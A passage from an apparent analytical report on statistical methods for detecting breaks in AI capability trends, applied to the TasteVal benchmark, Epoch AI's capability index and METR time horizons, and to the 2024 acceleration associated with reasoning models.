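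In the 20-model example, fitting two separate lines lowers the first term by 20 ln(60/36) = 10.2. The three extra parameters (a level, a slope and the break date) add 3 × ln 20 = 9.0 to the penalty. BIC therefore narrowly favors the break, although the break wasn't significant at 5% in the searched F test. Unlike the F test, BIC ranks models without a fixed rate of false positives. Its penalty also treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, which it isn't, for the reason Andrews gave. I would keep both models in a forecast when BIC favors the break only narrowly.

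A forecaster can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to check for a break as new models arrive, whereas the methods so far examine a finished series. Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced CUSUM for regressions in 1975. The analyst predicts each point from a line fitted to the points before it, divides the prediction error by its standard error, and adds the result to a running total. Positive and negative errors roughly cancel while the trend holds, but after a break the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero. For a straight line and 20 points, the 5% significance limits on the total widen from about ±4 at the start to ±12 at the end.

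A version from factory quality control keeps the old line fixed. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a new model beats that line. The total then becomes

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

and the forecaster raises an alarm when S passes a threshold such as 4. If a level shift puts every new model 1.5 standard deviations above the old line, S rises by 1 per release and passes 4 at the fifth. A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. The old line also has to be right. If its slope was slightly too low, every later model will tend to beat it, and S will eventually raise an alarm although nothing has changed.

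Bayesian changepoint models assign a probability to a break at each possible date and to no break. The analyst starts with prior probabilities and updates them according to how well each possibility accounts for the data. In the 20-model example, suppose a break and no break are equally likely at first. If the analyst considers only the one date fixed beforehand, the BIC approximation gives a break there a probability of 89%. If the analyst instead spreads the prior probability of a break evenly over 15 dates, and the other 14 fit no better than a single line, the probability of any break is only 37%. Neighbouring dates would normally fit fairly well too, which would raise that probability.

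The Bayesian calculation accounts for the search over break dates without a special table of critical values. When several dates are plausible, a forecaster can also weight each one's contribution to the forecast by its probability. However, the answer depends on the priors, including the one for the size of the break. A prior that gives substantial probability to enormous breaks lowers the calculated probability of a modest one.

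### What makes AI series difficult

Most of these methods were designed for economic data with hundreds of regular observations, but a frontier series may have only 17. If one side of a split has three models, fitting a line with two coefficients leaves one degree of freedom to estimate the noise, and the line can fit well by luck.

Keeping only record-setting models causes a subtler problem. A frontier series can never fall, but a bootstrap that shuffles residuals around a line will produce artificial series that do, so the test compares a series of records with series that aren't made of records. A better bootstrap would simulate all the models released, including those that set no record, and then pick out the records.

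Errors are also correlated from one model to the next. Successive models from one laboratory share data, methods and staff, so if one lies above the trend, the next probably will too. A run of high scores can then look like a new regime. If half of each error carries over to the next, the average of a long stretch of data has three times the variance it would have with independent errors. An F of 5.33 would then be much weaker evidence of a break. Simple bootstraps that shuffle residuals or flip their signs don't correct for this correlation because they destroy it.

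The scores are estimates. Old models' scores on an index such as the ECI can change when new benchmark results arrive, and a mistake in one benchmark affects many models' scores at once. Productivity estimates have the same problem. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* finds that conclusions about a slowdown since 1990 vary considerably from year to year, as statisticians revise the data and more observations accumulate. Researchers should therefore retest a break in an AI index on later versions of the index.

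Laboratories release more models in some periods than in others, so a few busy months can dominate a fitted line, and a greater number of small records can look like faster progress. In some of its checks, Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing straight lines between successive records and taking a value for every day. This gives each month equal weight but adds no information, so treating a thousand daily values as a thousand independent models in the F formula would make almost any bend look significant.

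A smooth curve can produce a positive result on every test for a break. If progress follows a quadratic curve with no noise and the models are evenly spaced, replacing one straight line with two removes 15/16 of the RSS. The best split is in the middle of the series, so the estimated break date moves as new models arrive. The estimated date of a real break should stay roughly the same, so re-estimating it every few months is an easy way to tell the two apart.

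### A full application: TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied a search of this kind to a new benchmark. TasteVal measures how well a model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. The model proposes experiments, and a separate, fixed AI agent writes and runs the code, so the model's programming skill matters less. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Twenty-four human experts attempted the eight tasks under the same limits.

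The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 20 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and fitted trends to the 17, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, that they counted as frontier models when released. They left GLM 5.3, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 out of the fits. Not all 17 set a record on TasteVal, since GPT-5.4 scored below the earlier GPT-5.2, so the fits avoid some of the problems with using only record scores.

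They then ran a Chow scan. At every release that left at least three models on each side, they fitted separate lines to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after the release and calculated the F statistic. To get a p-value, they repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series made from the single line fitted to all the models and its resampled residuals. They did this first with release date on the horizontal axis and then with each model's ECI score.

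| Measure | Horizontal axis | Largest F | Bootstrap p | R², one line to two | Doubling before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Release date | 26.5 | < 0.001 | 0.82 to 0.96 | 14.0 to 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier | ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 15.7 to 4.6 ECI points |

Both scans put the break at GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. The reported numbers are consistent. With 17 models, a rise in R² (the share of the variation that the lines account for) from 0.85 to 0.95 implies an F of about 13, and rounding explains the difference from the reported 14.5.

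The ECI version tests for an acceleration relative to general capability rather than over time. If models had become better at everything equally fast, the multiplier could have bent upwards when plotted against time but stayed on one line when plotted against the ECI. Instead, it bent upwards against the ECI, which means that skill at designing experiments, as TasteVal measures it, began to rise faster relative to general capability.

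Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how much compute it had used. The largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2. That exceeds the 5% threshold of 5.86 in Andrews's table, so an analyst relying on the table would have reported a second break. But the bootstrap p-value was 0.12, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. With so few models, this doesn't rule out a break in that measure, but it shows that the choice of threshold can change the conclusion.

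The date is less certain than the existence of a change, and it varies with the tasks and attempts sampled. When both were resampled 1,000 times and the date was searched for again each time, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of draws and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. Most of the rest put it at other nearby releases. Allowing for uncertainty in the date, the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break was 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date were fixed.

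The break still appeared after most changes to the method. Measuring every model directly against the experts, or forcing the two lines to meet, left the median doubling time between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Leaving out the two newest models weakened the evidence most, but 82% of draws still showed a break.

The scan compares two lines with one, and its small p-values reject the single line but don't show that the change was sudden. A smoothly accelerating curve would also leave a single line too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which is the pattern Jaffe and Sherburn found. The scan also could not have found a break at the arrival of reasoning models, because it needs at least three models before a break and the data includes only two from before o1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that something changed around the end of 2025, but it provides almost no evidence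 about 2024.

### Placebo dates

A significant break near an event doesn't show that the event caused it. One check is to run the same test at placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If the real date doesn't stand out from the placebo dates, there is little reason to attribute the break to the event.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tried this on monthly counts of US AI patent publications and Google searches about AI. For each month of 2022, they measured how much better two separate models, one for the 12 months before and one for the 12 months after, fitted than a single model for both periods. Four of the months contained a milestone, and the other eight served as placebos. The milestones were the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's AI Bill of Rights (October) and ChatGPT (November).

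February, a placebo month, scored highest at 0.358. DALL-E 2's month came second at 0.130, although the accompanying text says no milestone made the top three. ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. Milestone months averaged −2.09 and placebo months −2.26, a negligible difference.

This is a useful warning about stories that begin with a famous release, but it isn't evidence about capability trends. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, so inventions prompted by ChatGPT would mostly have appeared after the data ended. The placebo dates were also very close to the real ones. The 24-month windows for two neighbouring months share 23 months of data, so a real change in April would raise the scores for February and March too. Eight placebos are also too few for a conventional test, because a milestone would score higher than all of them by chance one time in nine.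 Reaching the 5% level takes at least 19 placebos.

Andrews used a similar idea to test for a break in the last few observations, where the sup-F search has little power and forecasters most need an answer. As Hansen describes it, the analyst calculates how badly the fitted model misses the latest block of data and each earlier block of equal length. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks with a miss at least as large as the latest one. For US output, the last three years gave a p-value of 0.20 for forecasts one quarter ahead, so they were not unusual. In a series of 17 AI models, testing the last four leaves ten earlier blocks, many of them overlapping. The p-value can then change only in steps of 0.1, and it falls below 0.1 only if the latest block misses the trend by more than every earlier block.

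## How large a break is and how soon it can be known

A forecaster who has found a break still needs to know its size, because slope ratios of 1.3 and 3 give very different dates for the same milestone. The later slope is usually the less certain of the two, because it is estimated from the few models released since the break.

The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical distance of the models from the line, t is each model's release date and t̄ is the average of those dates. Suppose six models arrive at even intervals over one year and σ is 1.5 index points. Their dates lie 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 years either side of the average, so the squared distances add up to 0.70 and the standard error is 1.5/√0.70, or about 1.8 points a year. If the same six models arrive within six months, every distance from the average date halves and the standard error doubles to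 about 3.6.

A 95% interval extends roughly twice as far, about 7 points a year either way in the six-month case. If the old rate was 10 points a year and the new one seems to be 20, the true new rate could be anywhere from 13 to 27.

Tracking releases for longer reduces the error more than having more models in the same period. Having twelve models in one year instead of six would reduce the error from 1.8 to 1.4, whereas a second year at the original pace of six per year would reduce it to 0.7.

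The analyst can also reduce the error by assuming that the trend did not jump at the break. If the old line is known exactly and the new line has to start where the old one ends, the error in the one-year example falls from 1.8 to 1.0. But if the trend did jump by 2 points, this fit overstates the new slope by 2.7 points a year.

### From two slopes to a ratio

The old slope is also uncertain, and dividing by it makes the interval for the ratio of new slope to old extend further above the estimate than below. Suppose the analyst has six models from the year before the break and six from the year after, with slopes of 10 and 20 points a year and the same scatter as before. The estimated ratio is 2, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.2. If the old slope is really 3.5 points lower, the ratio rises to 3.1, but if it is 3.5 points higher, the ratio falls only to 1.5. METR's estimate for Anthropic,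 which The Indian Express gives as 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is skewed in the same direction.

This interval covers only random scatter around the two lines. If progress was unusually slow during the baseline years, a return to normal will look like an acceleration. The baseline can also change later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a safety threshold based on the rate of progress, notes that older models might also score higher with better harnesses, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. Analysts would then have to re-estimate the old trend.

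An uncertain break date widens the interval further. In the TasteVal data, the doubling times of 14.0 months before the break and 3.0 months after it imply a slope ratio of 4.7. With the date fixed, Jaffe and Sherburn's interval for the later doubling time implies ratios from 2.9 to 6.1. When they re-estimated the date in each resample, the range widened to 2.8–8.2. Neither range includes uncertainty in the earlier doubling time, so the full uncertainty is greater.

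Searching for a break's date also tends to exaggerate the size of weak breaks, because the best-fitting split is often one where noise has increased the difference between the two slopes.

If progress speeds up smoothly, no single ratio of the later rate to the earlier one describes it. Suppose the rate starts at 10 points a year and rises steadily by 5 points a year each year. Two lines fitted to the first two years give a ratio of 1.4, but the ratio is 1.7 after four years and 1.9 after six. A longer series doesn't help a break test distinguish smooth acceleration from a break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, for polynomial curves and some gentler ones, the chance that the test finds a break approaches 1 as the series grows.

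### An experiment with artificial data

Ho and colleagues tested how soon their capability index would reveal a sudden acceleration, using artificial data in which they could choose the true break date.

In a typical setup, the researchers spread 600 simulated models randomly across 2020 to 2030. True capability rose linearly over time until the start of 2027, when the rate of progress increased by a factor of 2, 4 or 8. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points. They created 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the original rate, tested each model on a random quarter of them, and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

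They then acted as if they had only the scores. They estimated each model's capability, focused on frontier models, and fitted a line with a single bend, estimating the date of the bend as well. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a threshold. When they applied the method to real data, they used a threshold of 2, and the estimated ratio was just below it at 1.95.

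They repeated the experiment with noise from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline. They also compared an acceleration in all models with one in only a minority of them (25% according to the main text, 10% according to the appendix).

When every model accelerated and noise was at its baseline level, a doubling of the rate was detected within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average at the highest noise level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a minority did.

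The effect of noise is close to what the standard error implies. If models arrive at a constant rate, the error of the new slope is proportional to σ/L^1.5, where σ is the size of the noise and L is the time since the break. With eight times as much noise, L must be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long to give the same precision.

However, the size of the acceleration mattered surprisingly little. A fourfold acceleration adds three times as much to the slope as a doubling does, so by the same reasoning it should take about half as long to detect. The threshold may explain part of this. If the true ratio and the threshold are both 2, a good estimate still has only about a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. Noise probably caused some of the quick detections of a doubling by pushing the estimate up.

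Noise can do the same when nothing has changed. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on data without any acceleration, it detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They described the method as "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommended it for flagging possible accelerations for people to investigate. In its plain-language summary, Epoch AI wrote that it could "reliably detect" a two-fold speedup within two to three months, but left out the false-positive rate.

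Two to three months is probably also optimistic for real data. Six hundred models in ten years is five a month, and if they all accelerate, each one provides information about the frontier. In reality, most new models are well below the frontier, and months can pass between records.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule turns these error rates into the probability that an alarm is real:

P(break given alarm) = (prior × detection rate) / [prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

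Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress accelerated in a given period. Ho and colleagues reported how long detection took, but not what share of accelerations they eventually caught, so assume it is 90%. Out of 100 such periods, 20 contain a real acceleration and produce 18 alarms. The other 80 produce about 30 false alarms, so 18 of the 48 alarms, or about 37%, are real.

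| False-alarm rate | Probability of a break after an alarm | Probability of a break after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (lowest in the experiment) | 62% | 3% |
| 38% (average) | 37% | 4% |
| 54% (highest) | 29% | 5% |

With these numbers, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm. At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a break by 2.4, and the absence of one divides them by about 6. But this assumes that the method catches 90% of real accelerations. If it caught only 60%, the probability of a break after no alarm would be 14%.

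Tests can miss many real breaks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

A second indicator can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the probability of a break rises from 37% to 58% when both raise an alarm and falls to 9% when only one does. A second indicator that caught just 70% of real breaks but had a false-alarm rate of 10% would be more useful, because the probability of a break would be 81% if both raised an alarm.

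Indicators that share their errors add much less. Suppose the second indicator also raises an alarm 70% of the time when the first alarm is false and 95% of the time when it is correct. Two alarms then give only a 45% chance that the break is real. The ECI and METR's time horizon could have this problem. They use different tasks but cover many of the same models, so one unusually good release can set off both.

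Data about research inputs are more likely to have errors independent of those in benchmark scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests examining whether scores on benchmarks of AI research skill are also improving much faster, and whether the compute used for training or experiments has broken from its trend. Compute records don't depend on how well a model did on a set of benchmarks. A break in compute would also point to a cause, but the absence of such a break would not rule out a capability break caused by better methods.

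### Early warning and false alarms

A forecaster can reduce false alarms by waiting for more models, which delays detection, or by requiring a higher slope ratio, which misses more real breaks. The table below shows the effects of both in a simplified case. The old rate is 10 points a year, a new record arrives every 0.2 years and the scatter is 1.5 points. The forecaster knows the old rate and the possible break date exactly and checks once. The false-alarm columns assume that the rate stayed at 10, and the detection columns assume that it doubled.

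| Records since the possible break | Months | False alarms, threshold 1.5 | Detections, threshold 1.5 | False alarms, threshold 2 | Detections, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 32% | 68% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 17% | 83% | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 7% | 93% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% | 50% |

With a threshold of 1.5, waiting from the second month to the seventh cuts false alarms from about one in three to one in fourteen. With a threshold of 2, waiting makes false alarms rare but does not improve the chance of catching a doubling, because the threshold equals the true ratio. To catch accelerations of a given size, the forecaster needs a lower threshold than that size.

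Real forecasters often have even less data. When Todd asked whether three months of releases were the start of an acceleration, the latest point on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% time horizon was slightly above the trend but well within the confidence interval, so the results were compatible with both the old trend and the early months of a faster one.

The table is also based on a single check, whereas someone monitoring progress will check after every release. Each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. For a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate, five equally spaced checks on accumulating data raise the overall rate to about 14%. Ho and colleagues suggested that sequential testing methods, which statisticians designed for repeated checks, might make their detector more reliable.

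One such method keeps a running likelihood ratio. After each release, the forecaster calculates how probable the new score would be if the rate had doubled and how probable it would be if the old trend had continued, then divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the running ratio by the result. If the old trend does continue, the chance that the running ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many times the forecaster checks. If the forecaster initially gave a doubling a 20% probability, a running ratio of 20 raises that to 83%, assuming those are the only two possibilities.

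A break can be detected fairly quickly. In the simplified case, the old line is known exactly, there is no jump, and the first new record arrives 0.2 years after the break. The product then reaches 20 within five months about 70% of the time, and within seven months about 97% of the time. Detection would take longer if the break date were unknown, because the forecaster would have to average over the possible dates.

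Even so, the forecaster would know that something had changed well before knowing how large the change was. A level shift of 4 points would also push the product past 20 by the second record. The forecaster could tell it from a doubled slope only by including it as a third possibility.

The delay is longer if the concern is that AI systems are speeding up AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that developers achieve a model's gain in capability before that model can help them with research. A measured acceleration therefore reflects help from earlier models. By the time analysts confirm the acceleration, the laboratory may have been using the newer model for months.

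How long to wait before responding depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the probability that a break is real is 37%, responding is worthwhile when the benefit of acting on a real break is more than 1.7 times the harm of acting on a false one. Asking a laboratory for its compute records, or running more benchmarks on its latest models, takes so little effort that an early alarm is enough to justify it. A government that would have to rewrite its plans around a much earlier date has more reason to wait for a few more model releases, unless the delay would leave it too little time to act.

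## The 2024 acceleration and the arrival of reasoning models

By the end of 2025, laboratories had been releasing reasoning models for over a year, long enough for analysts to fit a trend to models released after the change of method. Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores instead of artificial ones and located the break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On the public index's scale, the rate rose from roughly 8 to 16 points a year.

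Epoch AI found nearly the same result in the public index after extending its scores back to December 2021. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. This adds little independent support, because both results come from the same kind of fit to largely the same benchmarks. METR's time horizon uses different tasks, and Epoch AI found a smaller and later acceleration there, of 40% in October 2024.

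The acceleration appears larger in METR's own figures. The time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days among models released since 2024.

| Measure | Break | Before | After | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units | April 2024 (estimated) | 0.352 a year | 0.689 a year | 1.95 |
| ECI | April 2024 (estimated) | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
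| Time horizon, two joined lines | October 2024 (estimated) | not given | not given | 1.4 |
| Time horizon, recent models against all | Start of 2024 (chosen) | 196 days per doubling, 2019–2025 | 89 days per doubling | 2.2 |

The choice of baseline could explain much of the gap between 1.4 and 2.2. If the horizon doubles every 89 days after a 40% acceleration, it was doubling every 125 days before the acceleration, which is already much faster than the seven-month trend.

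The 89-day figure dates from January 2026. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) accompanied a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the doubling time. In the January data, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is six doublings in 560 days, or one every 93 days. Lowering the Claude Opus 4.5 horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time to 99 days.

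METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months on the original plot. Three to four months is therefore a fair current estimate of the doubling time.

### Eight curves and four measures

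Most of these estimates assume that the trend consists of two straight lines. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared that shape with others by checking how well each predicted scores it had not yet seen. It fitted eight curves:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with one bend, if BIC favoured a bend
- a line with an added t ln t term, which steepens very slowly
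- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

It applied them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices of its own. The mathematics index combines question-by-question results from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition. The other index comes from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. Both use the same S-shaped formula as the ECI, but with a separate difficulty and slope for each question.

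Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the scores over the next six months, and recorded the typical error. It then added one observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Only errors on later models count, so a curve with many parameters gains nothing from fitting noise in the earlier data.

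Epoch AI had decided in advance to focus on forecasts six months ahead. It also varied the data, using record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or the best score to date on each day. To see how stable the ranking of curves was, it removed one model or a tenth of the daily values at a time and noted which curves then beat the leader. It described this check as approximate rather than a formal test.

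Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted scores best across the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. The reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of the other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line for all models predicted scores best.

These results are strong evidence against a single straight line on the first three measures. They support the two-line version less strongly, because the analyst had hindsight. In August 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because no laboratory had released any. A forecaster could not have used the split to predict the break, and it would have helped only after several reasoning models were out.

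### How much was a jump

The estimates of 1.95, 1.9 and 1.4 do not allow for a jump, and the scores that Epoch AI published with its 90% estimate show that this affects the size of the break. Of the 17 record-setting models in those scores, nine came before o1-mini. The other eight run from o1-mini, which set the record on 12 September 2024, to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

The next table gives the results of fitting ordinary least-squares lines to the two groups separately. The rows differ only in which model the old line starts from, so the new rate is the same in each.

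| Old line starts with | Old rate (points a year) | Jump in September 2024 (points) | New rate (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 13.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 13.6 | 4.3 |

The ratio is so unstable because the old line depends on very little data. Gopher and the next two record-setters appeared within 51 days and scored between 104 and 110. GPT-3.5 followed within two months at 118.6. These early scores make the old line steep, but they are also the least reliable. Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023, and the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110.

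Without them, the old trend line mostly reflects a slow period after GPT-4, when the record rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI started the ECI series with GPT-3.5, which may be why it found a ratio of two to three, compared with 1.9 in the earlier analysis.

"Progress doubled in 2024" is therefore a reasonable summary, but a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio. Forecasters need the new rate, about 13 to 15 points a year, which is better established than the old one. The jump added the equivalent of another four to seven months of progress at that rate. Counting it as part of the slope would make forecasts for the following years slightly too high.

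### Why the fitted break comes before o1-preview

Taken literally, a break in April 2024 means the faster trend began before the reasoning models that are supposed to have caused it. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini five months later, and a chart in Ho and colleagues' paper puts the break even earlier, in March. Two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, set records in May.

But a jump in September can make a fitted trend line bend in April. Suppose the trend jumps by d points and its slope rises by c points a year at the same time. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one d/c years before the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of just 3 points puts the meeting point five months early. In the first row of the table above, the lines meet about 11 months early, in October 2023. A fit that forces the lines to meet has to balance that point against the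 real scores from the months in between, so it will tend to date the break too early.

Individual models could also have shifted the estimated date of the acceleration. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, 4 points above GPT-4o from 11 days earlier, but the interval around its score runs from 125 to 134. If its true score was near the middle of that range, there was little sign of faster progress before September.

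Alternatively, something may really have changed in the spring. Laboratories might have been using reinforcement learning on coding problems, or training on better data, before they released a model that reasons at length, and the benchmark scores can't rule this out. However, the time horizon trend bends in October, a month after o1-preview. Neither series can date the change to within a few months, as the difference between their dates shows, so the early ECI date is only weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

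### Which part of the new method mattered

The term "reasoning model" covers several changes that arrived together. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning after pretraining, more compute used while answering, and reasoning tokens, which are the steps a model writes out before its answer. Since the best models adopted all of them within a few months, a trend line can't show how much each contributed.

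The distinction between reinforcement learning and extra compute spent on answering matters for forecasts because each has its own limit. Spending more compute on answering makes every answer slower and more expensive. Reinforcement learning needs training compute and a supply of problems on which attempts can be scored reliably.

Models that did not reason at length provide a rough control group. The next table compares five of them, and three reasoning models, with the old trend line, which starts at Gopher and is extended past September 2024. The scores come from Epoch AI.

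| Model | Released | Reasons at length | Old line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 135.0 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 136.6 | 137.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.7 | 137.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 137.7 | 146.8 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | No | 139.7 | 140.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | No | 140.2 | 142.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 140.3 | 150.0 |
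| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | 141.4 | 145.3 |

GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 are within a point of the old line, whereas the reasoning models are 7 to 10 points above it. The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are about 3 and 4 points above the line, but their 90% intervals include it. This is what one would expect if the new method caused most of the acceleration, and general improvements in compute or data quality caused a smaller part that also affected ordinary models. A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this explanation too. o1-preview scored 6.3 points more than the version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate.

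Ordinary models are an imperfect control group, though. Once reasoning models worked, laboratories had good reason to assign their best people and most of their new compute to them, so ordinary models may have fallen behind partly because they got less of both. The result also depends on where the earlier trend line starts. If it starts with GPT-3.5 instead, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 are about 4 points above the line, and ordinary models seem to have shared in more of the acceleration.

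The types of task involved suggest that reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Laboratories had targeted both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

WeirdML also tests programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Laboratories had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, which would explain why WeirdML shows no acceleration. The shortage of early data, which can hide a break, is an equally good explanation.

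Much less is known about work that depends on judgement. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weaker at such tasks, but not whether they have been improving faster since 2024. Testing that would require running the same tasks on models from before and after the break. Until then, the acceleration is well supported for software and mathematics and uncertain elsewhere.

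### Could the acceleration come from the measurement?

A more basic objection is that measuring acceleration requires a scale on which every step is the same size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. In making scientific breakthroughs, for example, the first few successes could matter more than all later improvements in the success rate, so a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in capability.

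Even so, forecasters can use the trend in time horizons to estimate when a model will reach a certain horizon, provided the horizon itself is worth forecasting. As explained earlier, a smooth change of scale also can't create or remove a sharp bend.

A bend in the measurement scale, however, can create an apparent break in the trend, and METR's scale may have one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all models, which predicted held-out results better. The curve was mostly close to straight but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Extending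 a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The frontier crossed the flat stretch at about the time of the supposed break. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes and o1 at 40. GPT-4o was still at about 5 minutes in May 2024, so most of the crossing happened in the seven months before o1's release in December. A modest improvement in ability could have produced much of that eightfold rise.

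The flat stretch doesn't explain the whole acceleration. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 4 minutes, doubling about every seven months. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons are both above the flat stretch, it doubled about every four months. If the scale is about equally steep below and above the flat stretch, progress still became almost twice as fast. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. The ECI, which doesn't use human working time, also began to rise faster in 2024.

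Other benchmarks are less reassuring than their number suggests. A critic of METR, writing in the AI news outlet Transformer, argues that they share many of the faults of METR's benchmark: annotators often guess how long a task takes instead of timing people, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and laboratories tune their models for all of them. A constant amount of tuning would inflate scores without changing the trend, so tuning could explain the break only if it increased in 2024. The spread of reinforcement learning on checkable problems could have caused such an increase. If so, the scores did start rising faster, but they overstate how much AI improved at other work.

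In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that on real tasks inside OpenAI, models succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes or less. The length extrapolated from benchmarks is 33 times greater, and he argues that the gap is widening. However, OpenAI's monthly figures begin in January 2026, so they can't show whether progress on real tasks sped up in 2024.

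### Changing the tasks and the human times

METR's new test suite of January 2026 shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, which makes progress 23% faster although the models were mostly the same. METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a smaller part to its new evaluation software. It gives no interval for either doubling time.

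Compared with the long-run figure of 196 days, the slope ratio rises from 1.8 to 2.2. The trend accelerates on both suites, but the difference of 0.4 between the two published ratios may be due only to changes in the test.

The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest, so the recent end of the trend depends on those estimates.

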